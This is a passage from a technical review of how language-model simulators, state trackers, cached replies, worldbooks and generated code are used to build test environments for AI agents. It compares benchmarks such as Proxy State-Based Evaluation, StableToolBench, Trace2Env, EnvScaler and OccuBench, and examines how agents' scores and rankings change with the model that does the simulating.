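| System facts | Balance of $100; no purchases; a valid source of funds; a catalogue in which the only running shoes cost $139 | Tool simulators, state tracker, judge |
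| Expected final state | Balance of $300; no purchases | Judge |
| Expected agent behaviour | Show no shoes, because all the running shoes cost more than $100 | Judge |

The last field shows how hard such scenarios are to write. Once Sarah has added $200, she can afford the $139 pair, so an agent that then shows it to her has arguably done what she asked. A judge that applies the scenario literally would fail that agent even if the record of the state were accurate.

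### What happens during one tool call

Two tool simulators, one for accounts and one for shopping, replace the company's software. Suppose the agent calls the account tool to add $200 to Sarah's balance.

1. The account simulator reads the system facts, the current record and the agent's request. The record still gives the balance as $100.
2. The simulator writes a reply, which confirms the payment.
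3. The state tracker reads the whole history, including this reply, and writes a new record with a balance of $300.
4. At the next tool call, the simulator reads the new record.

In symbols, with s₀ for the system facts and s̃ (read "s-tilde") for the record:

```
oₖ = tool(s₀, s̃ₖ₋₁, aₖ)
s̃ₖ = tracker(s₀, history up to and including aₖ and oₖ)
```

The tool simulator does not receive the conversation, so the record is its only source for anything that has changed since the start. The tracker updates the record after the simulator replies, and only if the call writes data and the reply reports success. So if the simulator wrongly approves a payment from an invalid card, the tracker will add the money to the record.

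A call that only reads data doesn't change the record, so if the simulator invents a detail in a search result, that detail isn't saved and the next search may produce a different one. Chuang and colleagues instruct the simulators to add nothing beyond the system facts, the record and the request. In one run they show, the agent asks for merchants' names and product links, and the simulator fills both fields with "n/a".

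The user simulator plays Sarah using her goal, her facts and a persona. The default persona is an efficient customer who states all her requirements at the start. When the conversation ends, one judge compares the final record and the transcript with the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the user or the agent was at fault. It has no option for failures caused by the tool simulator. A second judge looks for information that the tools or the user made up.

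### Updating the record or inferring it again

Chuang and colleagues' tracker never reads its own previous record, because errors may accumulate over a long run when each record is built from the last. *Statler* (2023), an earlier system for robots that move blocks, does build on its previous record. One model reads the stored state to decide what the robot should do, and another uses the stored state and the command to write a new state, which replaces the old one.

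Suppose the tracker fails to record booking 101 for room 2 of the hotel. If it builds each record from the last, every later record will list room 2 as free. If it instead rebuilds the record from the history, it may pick up the confirmation it missed. This is most likely to work before the mistake reaches the agent, because if the agent checks room 2, the simulator will report it as available and the history will then contain two conflicting replies.

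The disadvantage is that two inferences from almost the same history may disagree, so a balance can change between two calls although nobody touched it. Chuang and colleagues had three people check 50 records, each taken just after a tool call, and 92 per cent were correct. With so few records, the true rate could plausibly be from 81 to 97 per cent. If it were 92 per cent and errors were independent, 57 per cent of runs with ten calls would contain at least one wrong record. Many of these errors should be brief, because the model infers the state again at each call.

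A tracker that infers the state again from the full history at every call also has to process more text. Over 16 calls of equal length, it processes 136 calls' worth, compared with 16 if it read each call only once. Even with a complete history, models can get the state wrong. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), some models failed as the number of updates grew, and the weaker ones had particular trouble following people who swapped places in a line.

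A tracker that starts again at each turn also loses any detail it has made up that no reply has revealed. If it adds a bath to room 1 at turn 3 and no reply mentions the bath, that detail is gone at turn 4. The private record of Baldelli and colleagues can keep such details because the model reads the record back at every turn. Proxy State-Based Evaluation can't keep them, so its scenarios must specify every hidden fact in advance.

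### How much depends on the starting facts

Chuang and colleagues used 157 of their 208 scenarios to train agents and the other 51 to test them, running each test scenario ten times. The second judge found fabricated tool information in 1.33 per cent of test runs, or about 7 out of 510, and fabricated user information in 0.67 per cent.

They then deleted a random quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the system facts. The more they deleted, the more often the tool simulators fabricated information. Deleting user facts had the same effect on the simulated customer. This fits the WebShop result in *From Word to World*, where the simulator did far better when it started from real search results. A good part of the low fabrication rate comes from careful preparation, so a tester who adds a tracker to a specification with few facts should not expect a rate that low.

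The quality of the tracker also matters. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the tracker with GPT-4o, a weaker model, and changed nothing else, the rate of tool fabrication rose from 1.33 to 3.61 per cent, or from about 7 runs to 18. This was probably because the tool simulators were reading worse records.

These rates may miss the errors that a record is supposed to prevent. The paper defines tool fabrication as information that neither the system facts nor the agent's request supports. If Sarah adds $200 and the tool later reports a balance of $100, the reply is wrong, but it matches the system facts. The judge reads the whole run and might flag the reply anyway, though the definition does not require it to. The paper also reports no runs without a tracker, so it shows that a good tracker is better than a poor one, but not how much either improves on the history alone.

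### Do people agree with the judges?

The paper's abstract reports over 90 per cent agreement between people and the judges. In the appendix, which covers 50 conversations labelled by two experts, agreement is 94.7 per cent for each of the two kinds of fabrication but only 82.7 per cent for whether the agent completed the goal, which is the figure that matters for comparing agents. The abstract's figure is probably the average of these three, 90.7 per cent.

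The appendix describes these as cases in which both experts and the judge agreed. That cannot be quite right, because a percentage of 50 conversations must be an even whole number. The numbers do fit an average over the three pairs of raters, with 124 agreements out of 150 for goal completion. In that case, all three raters would have agreed on only about 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74 per cent.

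### Changing the models behind the test

In the default set-up, one model plays the user, the tools, the tracker and both judges. The paper names it as "GPT-5o", which may be a misprint for GPT-5. Chuang and colleagues repeated the test with two other combinations. The table shows how often each agent completed its goal. The trained version of Qwen3-30B learned from GPT-5's successful runs on the training scenarios.

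| Agent under test | Default model in every role | GPT-5 as simulators and tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 77.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The five agents rank in the same order in every column. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.5 points lower when its own model filled all the other roles than it did in the default set-up. This is good evidence that the ranking does not come from a model favouring its own family.

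The scores themselves are much less stable. Four of the five agents scored about ten or more points lower in the second column than in the first. If "GPT-5o" does mean GPT-5, only the judge changed between those columns. The second and third columns have the same judge, so the differences of 4.8 to 10.8 points between them come from the simulators and tracker. The gaps between agents also change. The trained Qwen3-30B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.3 points in the first column and by 9.4 in the third. A company could reasonably use this test to choose between two agents whose scores are far apart, but not to promise that its agent will complete 85 per cent of customers' requests.

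### Errors that a record preserves

A simulator can contradict the record it is given. In the task-manager example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt contained the correct status, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still rejected a valid call.

A wrong entry in the record can be worse than no entry because it makes the error consistent. Suppose a scenario tests whether an agent notices that Sarah's card is invalid, and the account simulator approves the payment by mistake. The tracker records $300, every later balance check returns $300, and the judge sees a transcript and a final record that agree. Without the record, a later reply might have contradicted the payment and exposed the mistake. Long and colleagues restrict their record to facts that the observed actions and replies support, but here the false reply would count as support. Using one model for every role adds to the risk, because a model that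 misreads the system facts when simulating the account may misread them in the same way when tracking the state and judging the result.

Even when only code can write to the record, the model still has to decide what belongs in it. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a story in several rounds and had them update a simulated world to match it. The models requested changes, and a program carried them out. The program rejected malformed requests but never added events that the models had forgotten. In one illustration, a courier brings a key card to a gate, and a guard opens the gate. In the record, the gate may end up open although the courier never handed over the card.

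On the nine stories that all eight models attempted, the models met 69 to 81 per cent of the requirements for events, objects and rules, but only 51 to 74 per cent of the requirements for how events relate to each other, such as which event must cause or precede another. Both scores fell over successive rounds. A final state can therefore look right even when the events before it could not have produced it, and a judge that compares only final states would miss such errors.

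A second test by Chen and colleagues shows how much an accurate record helps. Models had to predict how a world would change when they had only a rough description of its rules. Their F1 score would be 1 if they predicted every real change and no false ones. Without corrections, the average score fell from 0.27 at the start of a run to 0.04 at the end. When a program that calculated the true state returned the actual changes after each action, the average fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The tasks differed somewhat because the models also chose actions in the second case, but the corrections removed most of the decline. The tracker in Proxy State-Based Evaluation has only the simulator's replies to work from.

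## Can stored evidence, rules and code constrain the simulator?

To catch a false reply before a state tracker records it, a tester needs information from outside the model, such as saved replies from the real service, logs of the real system's behavior, or code that calculates the result. A tester who uses saved replies still needs a model to answer calls that nobody has made before. If code calculates the results, the model is used only before the test begins.

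### Saving real replies

ToolBench is a benchmark in which agents call thousands of online services. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4 per cent of calls to these services still succeeded. Most of the others failed because the service was no longer available. The benchmark could therefore be harder in one month than in another.

Their replacement first looks for a saved reply to the same call with the same arguments. If there is none, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, using the service's documentation and up to five saved examples. The system saves each new reply, real or simulated, so the next agent that makes the same call gets the same answer. When Guo and colleagues switched off half of the working services, agents' scores barely changed.

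The saved collection, or cache, holds 164,980 replies. Guo and colleagues measured how often it already contained the answer to an agent's call:

| Replies in the cache | Agents whose earlier runs helped to fill it | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original ToolBench data only | 12% | 11–12% |
| 92% of the final cache | 35–36% | 35% |
| The final cache | 97% | 76–91% |

The last 8 per cent of the cache's entries more than doubled the share of calls it could answer, probably because they came from recent runs on the benchmark's own tasks. A tester who writes new tasks can expect far fewer matches. The newer agents also made more unusual calls when their search strategy let them back up and try alternatives. The cache answered 76 to 78 per cent of those agents' calls, against 88 to 91 per cent for agents that worked straight through, and the model had to answer the unanticipated calls that remained.

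Like SynthAgent's saved replies, the cached replies don't depend on the state, so a second `cancel_booking(101)` would return the first call's confirmation. This does little harm when simulating a currency converter, but it makes the cache unsuitable for most business software. If GPT-4 Turbo makes up a price, the cache returns it to every later agent that makes the same call, and a different call about the same product may return a different price.

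### Training a model on saved replies

Three people compared 70 pairs of real and simulated replies for *StableToolBench* and could not reliably tell which was which. This shows only that the simulated replies looked plausible. A year later, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated replies with real ones word for word and found that GPT-4o's differed greatly from the real ones.

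Their alternative, MirrorAPI, is a small model trained on 95,272 request-reply pairs from 7,437 services. GPT-4o wrote some of the pairs because some services had few recordings. The researchers kept about 10,000 failed calls so that the model would learn to reject bad requests. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a simulated reply shares with the real one.

| BLEU score out of 100 | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
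|---|---|---|---|
| Services in the training data | 74–86 | 10–15 | 12–16 |
| New services, successful calls | 35.6 | 13.4 | 19.2 |
| New services, failed calls | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

MirrorAPI does very well on services it has seen, and on error messages, which probably vary little between services. Its score for successful calls drops by more than half when the service is new. On those calls, a judge rating how well replies followed the documentation gave o1-preview 7.67 out of 10 and MirrorAPI 6.86. Further training on 110,700 saved calls from StableToolBench raised MirrorAPI's BLEU score on that benchmark's calls from 27.1 to 84.9. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from having recordings of the same services.

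The better replies affected agents' scores. On 158 tasks whose real services all worked, agents scored about as well with MirrorAPI as with the real services, but clearly worse with GPT-4o as the simulator. However, MirrorAPI receives only the documentation and the current request, so its replies, like the cache's, can't reflect whether someone has already cancelled booking 101.

### Turning logs into a worldbook

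A stateful simulator needs information about how the real system behaves and what has happened in the current run. Trace2Env, a system by Long and colleagues, keeps the two separate. It suits a tester who has logs of a system but cannot run it.

Before the test, a language model reads the logs and compiles a worldbook, which has four parts:

| Part of the worldbook | For a hotel |
|---|---|
| Schemas: the possible actions and the fields of the state | `book_room` takes a room number; every room has a status |
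| Evidence: recorded calls with their exact replies | The confirmation that a guest received for room 14 last March |
| Abstractions: rules and conventions inferred from the evidence | A booking fails unless the room is available |
| Provenance: links from each rule to its evidence | The bookings, accepted and refused, that support the rule |

The model proposes rules and reviews them against the recorded cases. If five bookings succeeded and one failed, the failure may reveal a precondition missing from the rule. Only well-supported rules become executable, and there may be few. Long and colleagues obtained 12 candidate rules from 20 terminal sessions, and three qualified.

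The worldbook stays fixed during the test. A separate record holds the state of the current run, and a memory keeps the run's exact calls and replies. They are kept separate because the logs contain many facts that were true on another day but may not be true in the current run. For example, a log may show that room 14 was booked last March, but the hotel in the current run may have that room free or may not have a room 14.

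Suppose the agent now calls `book_room(2)`. A program retrieves similar entries from the worldbook, and fixed code labels each one as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format. For a simulated terminal, the code checks whether the entry involves files and names already established in the current run. In entries labelled uncertain or format-only, the program hides values from the old run, so the simulator can use the format of a confirmation without copying an old booking number.

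The simulator can then look things up in the worldbook, the state and the memory up to eight times per action before it proposes a reply and a list of state changes. The program applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks that each field exists, is allowed to change and has the right type of value. It also checks that the changes agree with any rule the simulator used and break no known constraint. If all checks pass, the program saves the new state and adds the call and reply to the memory.

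These checks would stop a booking that set the number of free rooms to "several". They might not stop one that marked room 2 as booked without lowering the count, because they catch an omission only if a rule or constraint covers it. This is a serious gap, since missed side effects were common in the one-step tests.

Another problem is that, in the published runs, the program discards rejected changes but keeps the proposed reply. An agent could therefore read that its booking succeeded while the record still shows the room as free, the kind of contradiction a record should prevent. Trace2Env has a stricter setting that reports a failure instead, but Long and colleagues did not use it for their results.

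### How much the worldbook helps

Long and colleagues tested single replies in seven environments. Four came from AgentWorldBench, and the other three were business applications that a model had written as code. GPT-5.2 judged the replies by the same five criteria as before.

| Average score out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Sol as simulator | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.51 | 68.71 |
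| Trace2Env's program without a worldbook | 70.79 | 70.35 |
| Prompt with five similar recordings | 73.76 | 73.06 |
| Prompt with worldbook content | 74.35 | 74.86 |
| Full Trace2Env | 75.94 | 75.75 |

Adding worldbook content to the prompt produces about three-quarters of the full gain for GPT-5.6 Sol and seven-eighths for DeepSeek. The lookups, the state record and the checks add only another 1.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.9 for DeepSeek.

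Long and colleagues also tested the system in the terminal environment with individual parts removed. With only the schemas, it scored 62.05. Adding recordings raised this to 64.18, while adding inferred rules without recordings gave 60.69, no better than the schemas alone. The full worldbook reached 64.89. Removing the state record lowered the score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the loss could be due to chance. But in a one-step test the system receives the true history at every turn, so a state record can add little.

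The gain also depends on how closely the test resembles the logs. The worldbook raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 17.9 points on the 42 terminal samples whose tasks also appeared in the logs, and by 3.7 points on the other 312. DeepSeek's score rose by 12.9 and 0.6 points respectively, though the 0.6-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

### One false success

The benefit is much clearer over whole runs. Long and colleagues ran the replay test with one agent on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks.

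| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success reported by the simulator | Success in replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld, plain prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

On ALFWorld, the plain prompt produced a success rate of 97 per cent, slightly closer to the true 93 per cent than Trace2Env's 88 per cent. But almost all of the plain prompt's successes were false, so a tester who compared only the success rates would have picked the wrong simulator.

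In one task, for example, the agent has to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table but can carry only one at a time. At turn 17, holding the first box, it types `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`. The real game does not accept this wording and returns "Nothing happens." The plainly prompted simulator instead returns a message that the box is on the table. The agent then picks up the other box, uses the same wording to put it on the table, and receives another success message. When these actions are replayed in the real game, the agent never lets go of the first box, so it cannot pick up the second. Every simulated reply after turn 17 is consistent with the false one, so a check for contradictions would not find the error.

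With Trace2Env, the simulator correctly responds that nothing happens. The agent checks its inventory and finds that it still has the box. After another failed attempt, it asks for help, and the simulator lists the valid commands, including `move`. The agent moves both boxes to the table, and the same actions succeed in the real game. The worldbook supplied the failure message and the help text, and the state record showed that the agent still had the box.

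The `put` command may explain much of the 3 per cent. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so a simulator that always accepts `put` would produce false successes in most of them. Long and colleagues do not report how many failures had this cause. If most did, one line about the command in the environment specification might have fixed much of the problem, and the result is weaker evidence about plain prompting in general than it seems.

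The SciWorld result is weaker. The improvement from 45 to 60 per cent amounts to six tasks, and at least 11 of the 35 tasks the agent completed in Trace2Env's version failed in replay. For comparison, the fine-tuned simulators in *From Word to World* averaged ratios of about 0.9 or more on both games, with different agents, after training on 40,000 runs of each. Trace2Env came close on ALFWorld with 40 recorded runs and no training, which is impressive if logs are scarce.

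### Writing the environment as code

If there are no logs, a model can write the environment as a program for the tester to run. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process. A model reads existing collections of agent tasks and works out what kind of system each task needs. It plans the state, rules and tools, then writes them as a Python class with one function for each tool. For each environment, models also generate starting data, tasks and functions that check the final state. An agent's score is the share of these checks it passes, so the test needs no judge.

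Running the code avoids the errors that Liu and colleagues found when models only read it, in environments taken from EnvScaler. But the code itself can be wrong. Suppose a model writes this function for the hotel:

```python
def cancel_booking(self, number):
    if number not in self.bookings:
        return {"success": False, "error": "No such booking"}
    room = self.bookings.pop(number)["room"]
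    self.rooms[room] = {"status": "available", "booking": None}
    return {"success": True}
```

It frees the room and correctly refuses a second cancellation, which a cache could not do. But it never raises `rooms_available`, so after one booking and one cancellation the count is still one when two rooms are free. Every agent that cancels a booking would get the same wrong count.

To catch such mistakes, EnvScaler uses two more models. One, which cannot see the code, sends 100 test calls, including some that should fail. The other reads the code, the reply and the state changes, and judges whether the tool behaved as expected. An environment passes if at least 85 per cent of the calls do, so up to 15 per cent can still fail. A model also decides what behaviour to expect, so if the real hotel charges for late cancellation and the generated one does not, the checking model would have no basis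 for flagging the difference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the generated business logic may differ from that of real systems.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, measured how often models get the rules right. Sixteen models wrote 101 small worlds in PDDL, a formal language that states the preconditions and effects of each action. The descriptions they worked from explained what each action was for but left its preconditions and effects to be inferred. The best model was DeepSeek-R1:

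| DeepSeek-R1 | First attempt | After up to three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds that run | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| F1 score for preconditions | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| F1 score for effects | 58.8 | 67.3 |

The F1 scores, given here out of 100, seem to include worlds that do not run as zeros. If so, the precondition score averages about 80 for worlds that ran on the first try and about 44 for those that ran only after repair. An error message shows a model why its code crashed, but a missing rule causes no crash and so no message. DeepSeek-R1 is almost two years old, and today's models would probably score much higher, but they would still have to guess any rule the description leaves out. Scores rose when the descriptions spelled out the preconditions and effects, so a detailed specification helps here as much as it does with a simulator.

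Generated environments can also contain impossible tasks, which make an agent that fails them look less capable than it is. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited 120 generated website environments and 720 tasks for each of several construction methods. The rate of tasks wrongly passed as feasible was 12.4 per cent in the unrepaired environments and 2.3 per cent after automatic checks and repairs.

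In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) allow for this kind of fault in their scoring. They generated 1,000 environments, each with a database and about 2,000 lines of code on average. Because the code sometimes crashes or updates the database incompletely, they have a judge read the transcript alongside the database changes. The judge can return one of four verdicts, including "Environment Error", which the judge in Proxy State-Based Evaluation cannot return.

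### Choosing between them

| | Saved replies, with a model for the gaps | Worldbook with checked updates | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | StableToolBench | Trace2Env | EnvScaler |
| Consistency | An identical call always gets the same reply, even when the state has changed | The state persists, but the model can still get a change wrong | The same call in the same state gives the same result |
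| Coverage | Any call to a documented service, with real data only for calls made before | Any action, with the best results for those that resemble the logs | Only the actions that the code provides for |
| Cost | Almost nothing for a saved reply, one model call for a new one | About $0.19 and five model calls per terminal action with GPT-5.6 Sol | About $1 per environment, then almost nothing per call |
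| Errors that remain | Outdated or invented replies that become permanent | Missed side effects, and replies that survive a rejected update | Wrong or missing rules, repeated in every run |

At these prices, generated code becomes cheaper than Trace2Env after about six calls, although the $1 excludes the cost of environments that fail the quality check. Trace2Env also has a cheaper mode that replaces repeated lookups with one fixed retrieval. On terminals, this mode keeps about 80 per cent of the improvement over a plain prompt for 29 per cent of the cost.

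Code is the obvious choice for a system with a limited set of actions and clear rules, such as hotel bookings. Code fails when the agent does something that the programmer, human or model, did not foresee. If the agent asks for a late checkout and no function handles that, it gets an error where a real receptionist might have agreed. For the same reason, EnvScaler offers little support for open environments such as web search. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that a simulator "trades determinism for generality", and gives search engines as an example of a system that is impractical to generate as code.

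A tester can also split the simulation between code and a model. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), a language model writes code for the preconditions of each action, its direct effects and predictable changes such as paying fixed salaries, while a probabilistic model handles the uncertain parts. The survey by Li and colleagues lists combinations of code and neural models as a direction for future research. In the hotel, code could handle bookings and cancellations while a language model plays the receptionist and answers requests that no function covers. The language model would need to read the coded state before every answer and change it only through the booking functions. Otherwise it could promise the agent a room that is already booked.

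## How much do an agent's results depend on which model simulates the world?

Without logs or code to constrain the simulator, a tester relies on the model to fill every gap in the specification. Two models can fill the same gap differently, so an agent may face a different test depending on which one simulates the environment. OccuBench, the benchmark of professional jobs by Hu and colleagues, tests this directly by running the same agents on the same tasks with three different simulators.

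### How OccuBench makes and scores its tasks

Hu and colleagues divided each of their 100 job scenarios into 16 sub-topics. Each sub-topic has a reference document covering the terminology, workflows and constraints of the job. Language models used these documents to generate the environment specifications, the agent's instructions, a solution plan and the scoring criteria.

The system then ran each task several times, with and without the plan, using Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. A judge decided by majority vote whether each attempt met the criteria, and a repair step fixed faulty tasks before another attempt. Hu and colleagues dropped tasks that the agent always completed without the plan, tasks that it never completed, and tasks with invalid tool definitions. When a task had versions at several difficulty levels, they kept the version with the lowest success rate. This left 382 tasks,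 averaging 5.5 tools each. An agent's score is its completion rate, the share of these tasks in which its run meets the criteria.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 15 models scored between 53.4 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79.6 per cent (GPT-5.2). No model came first in every industry. GPT-5.2 scored 94 per cent in science but only 67 per cent in commerce, where Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 81. But the published percentages imply only 16 tasks in science and 21 in healthcare, so the difference between 76 and 81 per cent in healthcare is one task. The overall scores are more reliable, with a standard error of just over two percentage points.

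### Faults that the tester adds

Fault injection deliberately changes the environment. Hu and colleagues add a rule under which the simulator disrupts the run twice, for two consecutive calls each time, after which the tools work normally again. In one condition, the disruptions are open errors, which are visible failures such as timeouts. In another, they are silent faults, which are replies that look normal but have missing fields, shortened lists or outdated values. A third condition mixes the two.

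Across nine models, the average completion rate fell from 67.5 per cent without faults to 62.6 with open errors, 53.4 with silent faults and 54.4 with the mixture. All nine did worse with silent faults than with open errors, presumably because an error message prompts the agent to try again, whereas the agent can mistake a shortened list for a complete one. *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation*, which tested agents in thousands of simulated scenarios, also found that the environment's reliability was the dominant factor in their success.

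In one OccuBench task, the agent must work out whether a building with 15 rental units earns enough to cover its debt payments, with a required ratio of income to payments of 1.20. A silent fault shortens the list of units to two. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed, requested the list again, received all 15 units and calculated a ratio of 1.19, which is just too low. Kimi K2.5 also requested the list again but got the same two units. It assumed that the other 13 were similar and reported a ratio of 1.72.

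Kimi's assumption was a bad mistake, but the result was also partly bad luck, because the fault was still active when Kimi tried again. The simulator determines when each fault begins, and agents make their calls in different orders, so two agents in the same condition may face different disruptions.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that silent faults are harder than mixed ones. The evidence for this is weak, since five of the nine models did worse with mixed faults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored ten points higher with mixed faults than with silent ones, and without that model the averages for the two fault types are almost identical.

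### The same tasks with another simulator

Hu and colleagues then repeated the test without faults for eight of the nine agents, using Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2 as simulators. The agents' instructions, the specifications and the scoring criteria stayed the same.

| Agent under test | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
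| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

The choice of simulator can affect scores more than a major change to the agent. Switching the simulator to Qwen 3.5 Plus lowered the average score by about as much as open errors did. Switching it to GPT-5.2 lowered the average by almost 39 points, nearly three times the effect of silent faults on the same eight agents. By comparison, GPT-5.2's score as an agent rose by 27.5 points when Hu and colleagues increased its reasoning effort from none to the maximum.

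GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators, but Hu and colleagues judge it the worst simulator. An agent does well by working out what is probably true and acting on it, whereas a simulator has to keep to what the specification contains.

### Three failures, and who caused them

Hu and colleagues explain the low scores by describing three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator and failed when GPT-5.2 was. They believe the agent's strategy was correct each time and the simulator caused the failure. The published runs only partly support this.

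The first is the emergency ward where GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms. The agent was told to discharge a patient from Exam Room 2 and move another patient into "the vacated room". It discharged the first patient correctly, then put the second in one of the added rooms. The simulator should not have added the rooms, but the agent also ignored an explicit instruction. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, there was no other empty room to choose, so the test could not have revealed this mistake.

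In the second task, the agent has to assign an urgent support ticket to a database specialist in a North American time zone. The right person is Raj, who is in tier 2. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the environment, the agent searched for staff in tier 2 or above and found Raj and a manager. With GPT-5.2, it searched for tier 3 or above, found only the manager, and assigned the ticket to them. A correct search for tier 3 or above would leave Raj out, so the failure seems to be the agent's own, unless an earlier reply misled it about the tier. Hu and colleagues, however, call Raj's absence from the results an omission by the simulator.

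The third is the order return that GPT-5.2 refused because it treated the year as 2026. Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule, but both simulators had already shown the agent an order record with the line "return_window: 30 days". The specification evidently did not make clear what the date was or whether the returns tool should enforce the window. GPT-5.2 enforced it, as many real shops' software would, while Gemini 3 Flash approved the return.

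The simulator's rejection of the return is an error in one sense, because the scoring criteria require an approved return and the rejection made that impossible. But the specification left the date open, so rejecting the return is at least as reasonable a reading as approving it, and the fault lies mostly in the specification.

Only the first case contains a clear simulator error, and three cases are too few to explain the whole drop, which is a net loss of almost 150 tasks per agent.

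### Tasks selected to suit one simulator

Part of the drop may come from how Hu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a task only if an agent had completed it at least once with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. They did not require this for the other two simulators.

This would favour Gemini 3 Flash even if all three were equally good. Suppose a tester drafts 1,000 tasks, and simulators A and B each make 700 of them solvable. A and B fill gaps in the specifications in unrelated ways, so a task that is solvable with A has only a 70 per cent chance of being solvable with B. If the tester keeps only the 700 tasks that are solvable with A, about 490 of them will be solvable with B. An agent that completes 80 per cent of solvable tasks will then score 80 per cent with A and 56 per cent with B. Filtering with B would reverse the scores.

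The filter probably doesn't explain everything. Qwen 3.5 Plus had no part in the selection either, but its average is only 4.5 points lower. GPT-5.2 must have departed further from the specifications, unless Qwen and Gemini happen to fill gaps in similar ways. The choice of difficulty also works in the opposite direction, because some versions of a task had the lowest success rate due to bad luck or a quirk of Gemini 3 Flash, and those should become easier with another simulator.

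A direct test would build and filter a set of tasks with GPT-5.2, then run them with Gemini 3 Flash. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend rechecking whether tasks are solvable after changing the simulator.

The results in *Implicit Intelligence* may also depend on which model simulates its iPhone. Claude Opus 4.5 was the simulator while the researchers wrote and checked the scenarios, and they kept a scenario only if at least one leading model passed it fully and at least one scored 70 per cent or less. The paper argues that any sufficiently consistent model could simulate the phone, because the specification fixes the reply to every action. That is plausible, and Claude Opus 4.5 came only third as an agent, so it had no obvious advantage in its own simulation. Running the scenarios with a second simulator would test whether the specification does fix every reply.

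### Levels and ranks

Changing the simulator affects the agents' scores much more than their ranking. The table uses the same eight agents throughout, which form 28 pairs, and we can count how many pairs keep the same order as in the original test. A random order would preserve 14 on average.

| Environment | Average score | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no faults (original) | 67.9% | 28 |
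| Gemini 3 Flash, open errors | 62.6% | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, silent faults | 54.4% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mixed faults | 54.5% | 26 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, no faults | 63.4% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2, no faults | 29.3% | 21, and one tie |

Even with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, which more than halves the average score, three-quarters of the pairs of agents keep their order. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus agree on 23 pairs, almost as many as the two better simulators do. In the test by Chuang and colleagues, five agents similarly stayed in the same order although their scores moved by up to about 12 points.

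Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus rank four pairs of agents differently when used as simulators. Hu and colleagues say that these pairs all involve middle-ranked agents with small gaps, but one pair is Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, the lowest-ranked agent. Kimi leads MiniMax by 10.2 points with Gemini 3 Flash and trails it by 2.3 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. Kimi falls below both MiniMax and GLM-5 in all five of the changed environments. Where the change adds faults, this may reflect a real weakness, since in one task Kimi gave up after a single server error with three of its four required actions undone. Changing the simulator adds no such faults, so Kimi's lead over those two agents may depend on something particular to Gemini 3 Flash.

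The ranking of the agents is also less certain when GPT-5.2 is the simulator, because seven of the eight score between 23.0 and 33.5 per cent, and Kimi and GLM-5 are only two tasks apart. If a task has become impossible, every agent fails it, so the result doesn't help the tester judge which agent is better.

A simulator might also favour agents built on the same model. OccuBench shows no clear sign of this, and Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from fourth place to sixth when it was also the simulator. But in *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage another person's emotions, both simulators gave their own model a higher score. With those models excluded, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. The simulator in EIBench also assigns the score, which may explain the bias.

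### Changing the simulated customer

More studies have varied the model that simulates the customer than the model that simulates the environment. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as the agent in 375 customer-service tasks with coded tools, using seven different models to simulate the customer. Depending on the customer model, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across all tasks and from 58.8 to 88.6 per cent in the retail tasks.

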